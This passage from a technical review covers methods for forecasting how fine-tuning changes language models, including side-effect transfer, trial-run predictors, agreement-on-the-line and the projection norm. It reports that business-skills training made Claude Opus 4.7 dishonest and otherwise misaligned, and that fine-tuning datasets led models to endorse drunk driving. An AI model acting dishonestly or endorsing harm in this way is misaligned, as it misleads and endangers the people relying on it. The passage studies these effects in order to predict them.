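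Neither study tested the combined forecaster on this collection. Language models newer than those in these experiments are available, but they may not forecast better. Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more accurate. In the earlier benchmark, the best directly prompted forecaster was Claude Opus 4.6, ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

### Whether side effects carry over to other models

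Anyone who forecasts mainly from the dataset assumes that different models will respond to it similarly. Ye and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning five other models on every dataset: two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and three Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion. They counted an effect as carrying over if a model showed the behaviour significantly more often after fine-tuning than before.

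The effect carried over to all five models for 72% of the datasets, and to the largest model for 82%. The rate varied by behaviour. 85% of the nineteenth-century datasets affected all five models, compared with only 55% of the datasets that led a model to endorse drunk driving.

Surprising effects carried over to other models less often. Of the datasets whose effect the automated forecasters predicted correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those whose effect all the forecasters missed. This may be because weak effects are both harder to notice in the data and less likely to appear in another model. Some surprising effects may also depend on details of the original Qwen model that no one could identify from the text alone.

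Some effects also disappeared when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same dataset again. Fine-tuning results can vary with the random seed, so a search that keeps datasets after one successful run will include some that succeeded partly by luck. If a forecaster predicts no effect for such a dataset, the dataset's label will mark the prediction wrong even though it may be right for most runs.

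The effects were often modest, so the models could still behave differently even when an effect carried over. All five models were also small by current standards. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues includes larger models and tests more directly whether results from weaker models help predict how stronger ones will behave. When three frontier models were shown how weaker models had responded to the same dataset, the AUROC of their forecasts rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Results from just one weaker model produced most of the improvement.

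That is below the combined forecaster's 0.801, even though the combined forecaster had no results from the dataset in question. The two forecasts also combined their information differently, so the comparison does not show that reading the data is more informative than training a weaker model on it. Adding the weaker models' results to the regression would be a fairer test.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

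A side effect of this kind also occurred in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a business-skills dataset and say that the discovery came after deployment.

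Removing the training weakened the model's business skills. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at its maximum effort setting and $7,971 at its high setting. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at maximum and $5,787 at high. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviour in the simulation, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging dishonesty.

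The case shows that useful training can have a harmful side effect without anyone planting a flaw. It is weaker evidence about how predictable such effects are, because Anthropic does not say how much of the dishonesty came from this training, and the two models may differ in other ways.

Anthropic discusses the case as an example of how training environments affect alignment, which suggests that the model may have learned by acting in simulated situations. A forecaster would then have to predict what the model would do in those situations and which actions would earn a reward. Chen and colleagues' forecasts cover only supervised fine-tuning, where the answers the model will learn from are already in the dataset.

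## What a short trial run or a finished model adds

Forecasts made by reading a dataset contain little information about how a particular base model will respond to it. A short trial run provides some of that information using a fraction of the compute needed for full fine-tuning. A finished model provides much more, but only after training is complete.

### A hundred steps of training

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the score of a planned fine-tuning run from measurements of the dataset and signals from a trial run of 100 training steps. Fourteen *static* features describe the data, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and outliers, and its perplexity under the base model. Ten *dynamic* features come from the trial run, including the initial loss, how quickly and smoothly the loss falls, whether successive gradients point the same way, and sharpness. A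 set of decision trees, fitted to the results of earlier runs, turns these 24 features into a predicted score.

The researchers did more than 1,300 low-rank fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and varied the data by taking subsets, selecting subjects and adding noise to up to 20% of the labels. They predicted accuracy on the MMLU exam, averaged over three seeds. The table shows results for 370 held-out runs, with the root mean squared error in percentage points.

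| Forecaster | Error | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Loss extrapolated from the trial run | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Perplexity of the dataset | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| Static features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Dynamic features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Speed at which the loss falls in the trial run | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| Scores of much smaller models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The static version makes its forecast before training, and adding the trial run more than halves its error. Some of this gain may come from information the developer already had, because the runs also differed in learning rate and batch size, and neither is among the 24 features. The static version therefore gives the same forecast for two runs on the same data with different learning rates, while the trial run reflects the difference indirectly. Adding these two settings to the static version would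 show how much the trial run itself contributes.

The candidates' final scores also varied widely. The reported errors and R² values imply a standard deviation of about 17 points, and only 44% of the held-out runs scored above 50%, so a forecaster can do well on this pool by recognising the bad runs. If a developer trains only the candidates forecast to score at least 55%, almost all of them do, and the developer misses about one in twenty of the runs that would have reached that score. With a threshold of 70%, only about 28% of the selected runs reach it. That figure is rough because only about 11 of the 370 runs scored that high, but it suggests that the forecaster is better at discarding poor candidates than at finding the best.

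One forecast takes less than 5% of the compute of a full run, but building the forecaster took about 930 full runs, not counting repeated seeds. At the 55% threshold, screening saves 58% of the compute, so a developer would have to screen about 1,600 more candidates to make up for the compute used to build the forecaster. Forecasters built from fewer runs were less accurate. With about 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the error was 5.02 points.

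These tests involve a distribution shift for the fine-tuned model, which learns from general instructions and then answers exam questions, but almost none for the forecaster. Luo and colleagues split the runs at random, so a test run could use a variant of the same source data as runs in the training set. They also fitted a separate forecaster for each base model and benchmark. To forecast accuracy on HANS in this way, a developer would first need hundreds of fine-tuned models with known HANS scores.

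### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Once several models exist, their accuracy under shift can often be estimated without labelling any shifted examples. The method starts from a pattern that Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 and called *accuracy-on-the-line*. On many test sets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift, and the relation is close to

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

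where Φ⁻¹ again converts a rate into a point on a normal distribution, and a and b are the same for all the models.

Finding a and b this way requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead measured *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When the accuracies of neural networks closely followed a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks did too, with almost the same a and b. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy.

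In this invented example, a developer has three models, A, B and C.

| Pair | Agreement in-distribution | Agreement under shift |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 76.6% |
| A and C | 85% | 70.2% |
| B and C | 80% | 64.6% |

For A and B, Φ⁻¹ converts 90% to 1.28 and 76.6% to 0.73. The developer converts the other two pairs the same way and fits a line, which gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.3. The developer then applies the line to each model's in-distribution accuracy.

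| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Φ⁻¹ | 0.8 × Φ⁻¹ − 0.3 | Estimated accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 1.18 | 0.64 | 74% |
| B | 84% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 69% |
| C | 80% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 65% |

A more elaborate version also uses each model's agreement with the others under shift. The next table shows its average error on four image datasets and how closely accuracy and agreement followed a line.

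| Shift | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (photographs collected again) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| fMoW (satellite images, new years and regions) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

The method failed on the last two, but the poor fit of the agreement line gave a warning that required no labels.

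### Making fine-tuned models differ enough

Baek and colleagues mostly studied independently trained image models. Models fine-tuned lightly from one base model stay more alike, so they may make the same mistakes on shifted inputs. If they do, their agreement falls less than their accuracy, and the method overestimates accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of making the models differ: giving each one a new random head, shuffling the training data, or training each on a different 10% of the data. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score. The first two rows are for question answering on new kinds of text, and the third is for models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on SNLI.

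| Test | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line, but the error on SNLI was still large. It fell to between 2% and 3% when Saxena and colleagues combined random heads with different base models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate gave a similar error on SNLI, 2.5%, but its errors on question answering were above 23%.

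The models from different families all lay close to one accuracy line, so the line might also be useful before training. A developer with several finished models for a task could fit the line to them, forecast the next run's in-distribution accuracy, and use the line to convert that forecast into an estimate of accuracy on the shifted test. In the example above, forecasting 86% for model B instead of 84% would raise the estimate under shift by 2.4 points. Saxena and colleagues did not test this use.

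### Where the line fails

Models with different random heads can still make the same mistakes, and the method is least reliable when every model learns the same shortcut. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues had different random heads, yet none got more than 4% of the HANS passives right. Since HANS has only two possible answers, any two of these models must agree on at least 92% of the passives, which is close to their average agreement of 93.1% on MNLI. Such high agreement would suggest almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell from 84% to 1%.

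An accuracy line is also little help in predicting how models with nearly equal in-distribution scores will differ out of distribution. These BERT models, for example, had widely varying results on the swapped pairs. Boglioni and colleagues' partial correlations concern the variation that the line doesn't explain.

Errors in the training labels can also break the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), image models learned to recognise digits whose colour was a spurious feature. The relation held when the labels were clean, but not when some were wrong and the models fitted them. Stopping training before the models fitted the wrong labels restored the relation.

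Saxena and colleagues found that the method could not reliably predict the accuracy of pre-trained models used without fine-tuning, and they left long-form answers for later work. A broader test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), applied ten methods that need no labels from the shifted data, including agreement, to 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. Almost all the datasets contain images, so the benchmark provides little evidence about language models.

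### Retraining on the model's own answers

The projection norm estimates out-of-distribution error from a single finished model. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) computes it in three steps.

1. Let the fine-tuned model label m shifted examples.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on those labels, giving weights θ̃.
3. Fine-tune another copy on m examples from the original training set, giving weights θ_ref, and compute the distance ‖θ_ref − θ̃‖.

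A larger distance predicts a higher error. Intuitively, when the shifted inputs have little in common with the training data, the fine-tuned model's labels pass on less of what it learned, so the new copy ends up further from the reference.

On corrupted images, the projection norm ranked test sets almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. For BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on HANS, SNLI and other inference datasets, the average correlation was 0.73. The entropy of the model's output probabilities, which takes much less compute, also reached 0.73. The projection norm explained 60% of the variance in error, against 52% for the next best method, but this is a modest advantage with only about a dozen test sets. The projection norm also needs roughly 1,000 examples from the shifted distribution, since on one image dataset R² fell from 0.94 with 1,000 examples to 0.47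 with 100.

Baek and colleagues later compared the two methods on corrupted images. Agreement was slightly better at ranking and explained as much variance, but it used 29 additional models. *ODP-Bench* excludes methods that train further models, so it did not test the projection norm.

### Ten labelled examples

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) asked how much a developer gains by labelling ten shifted examples. They created models with similar in-domain accuracy by adding different amounts of shifted data to the training set, then tried to predict which model in each pair would do better on the full shifted test set.

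Their main method uses *feature attributions*, which score how much each word contributed to a model's answer. For HANS, they looked at the words shared by the premise and hypothesis, since a model that weights these words heavily may be relying on overlap. The table compares the best attribution measure for each test with plain accuracy on the ten examples.

| Test | Accuracy on ten examples | Best attribution measure |
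|---|---|---|
| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase of the premise | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% |

Attributions help most when two models perform similarly. In one of the artificial tasks of Warstadt and colleagues, an attribution measure always identified the better of two models that scored 95% and 98%, while accuracy on ten examples did so 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But choosing the right measure requires knowing the shortcut, and Singhal and colleagues identified the best measure only by comparing the results. When the models had different architectures, some measures almost always picked the same one, whether or not it was better. For a developer who has finished models and can label a few shifted examples, accuracy on those examples is the safer first choice. *ODP-Bench* did not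 test this approach because it covers only methods that don't use shifted labels.

### Costs and requirements

Once a model is finished, a developer can test it directly for any side effect they can name, so forecasts of side effects are mainly useful before then. The table compares the main predictors, including those from earlier sections.

| Stage | Predictor | What it needs | Cost of a forecast | What it predicts |
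|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Relative extractability | Named features and examples that separate them | Several small fine-tuning runs per feature | Which feature the model will rely on |
| Before training | Ambiguous-data test | Two named rules and a task that fits both | A small fine-tuning run | Which rule the model prefers when the data fit both |
| Before training | Few-shot accuracy | Labelled examples of a task | Running the base model | Which base model will do better in-distribution |
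| Before training | Perplexity of training data | Token probabilities | One pass over the data | Which dataset will bring larger gains or less forgetting |
| Before training | Activation distance | Activations on training and test prompts | One pass over both | Which groups of prompts harmful training will affect most |
| Before training | Adding the average activation | Control of activations and a named behaviour | 10% to 26% of a short fine-tuning run | Direction of a change in behaviour |
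| Before training | Persona vectors | Responses for and against each value | Generating and processing the responses | How training on one value affects others |
| Before training | Reading the dataset | Training data and results of earlier runs | Calls to language models | Probability of a named side effect |
| Trial run | Fine-tuning a weaker model | A smaller model and tests for side effects | One cheaper fine-tuning run | Side effects in a stronger model |
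| Trial run | TuneAhead | Hundreds of earlier runs scored on the same test | Under 5% of a full run | Score on that test |
| Finished model | Agreement | At least three varied models and unlabelled shifted inputs | Running the models and training any that are missing | Accuracy on the shifted inputs |
| Finished model | Projection norm | About 1,000 unlabelled shifted inputs | Two further fine-tuning runs | Which test sets will have higher error |
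| Finished model | Accuracy on a few examples | About ten labelled shifted inputs | A few minutes of labelling | Which finished model will do better on that test |
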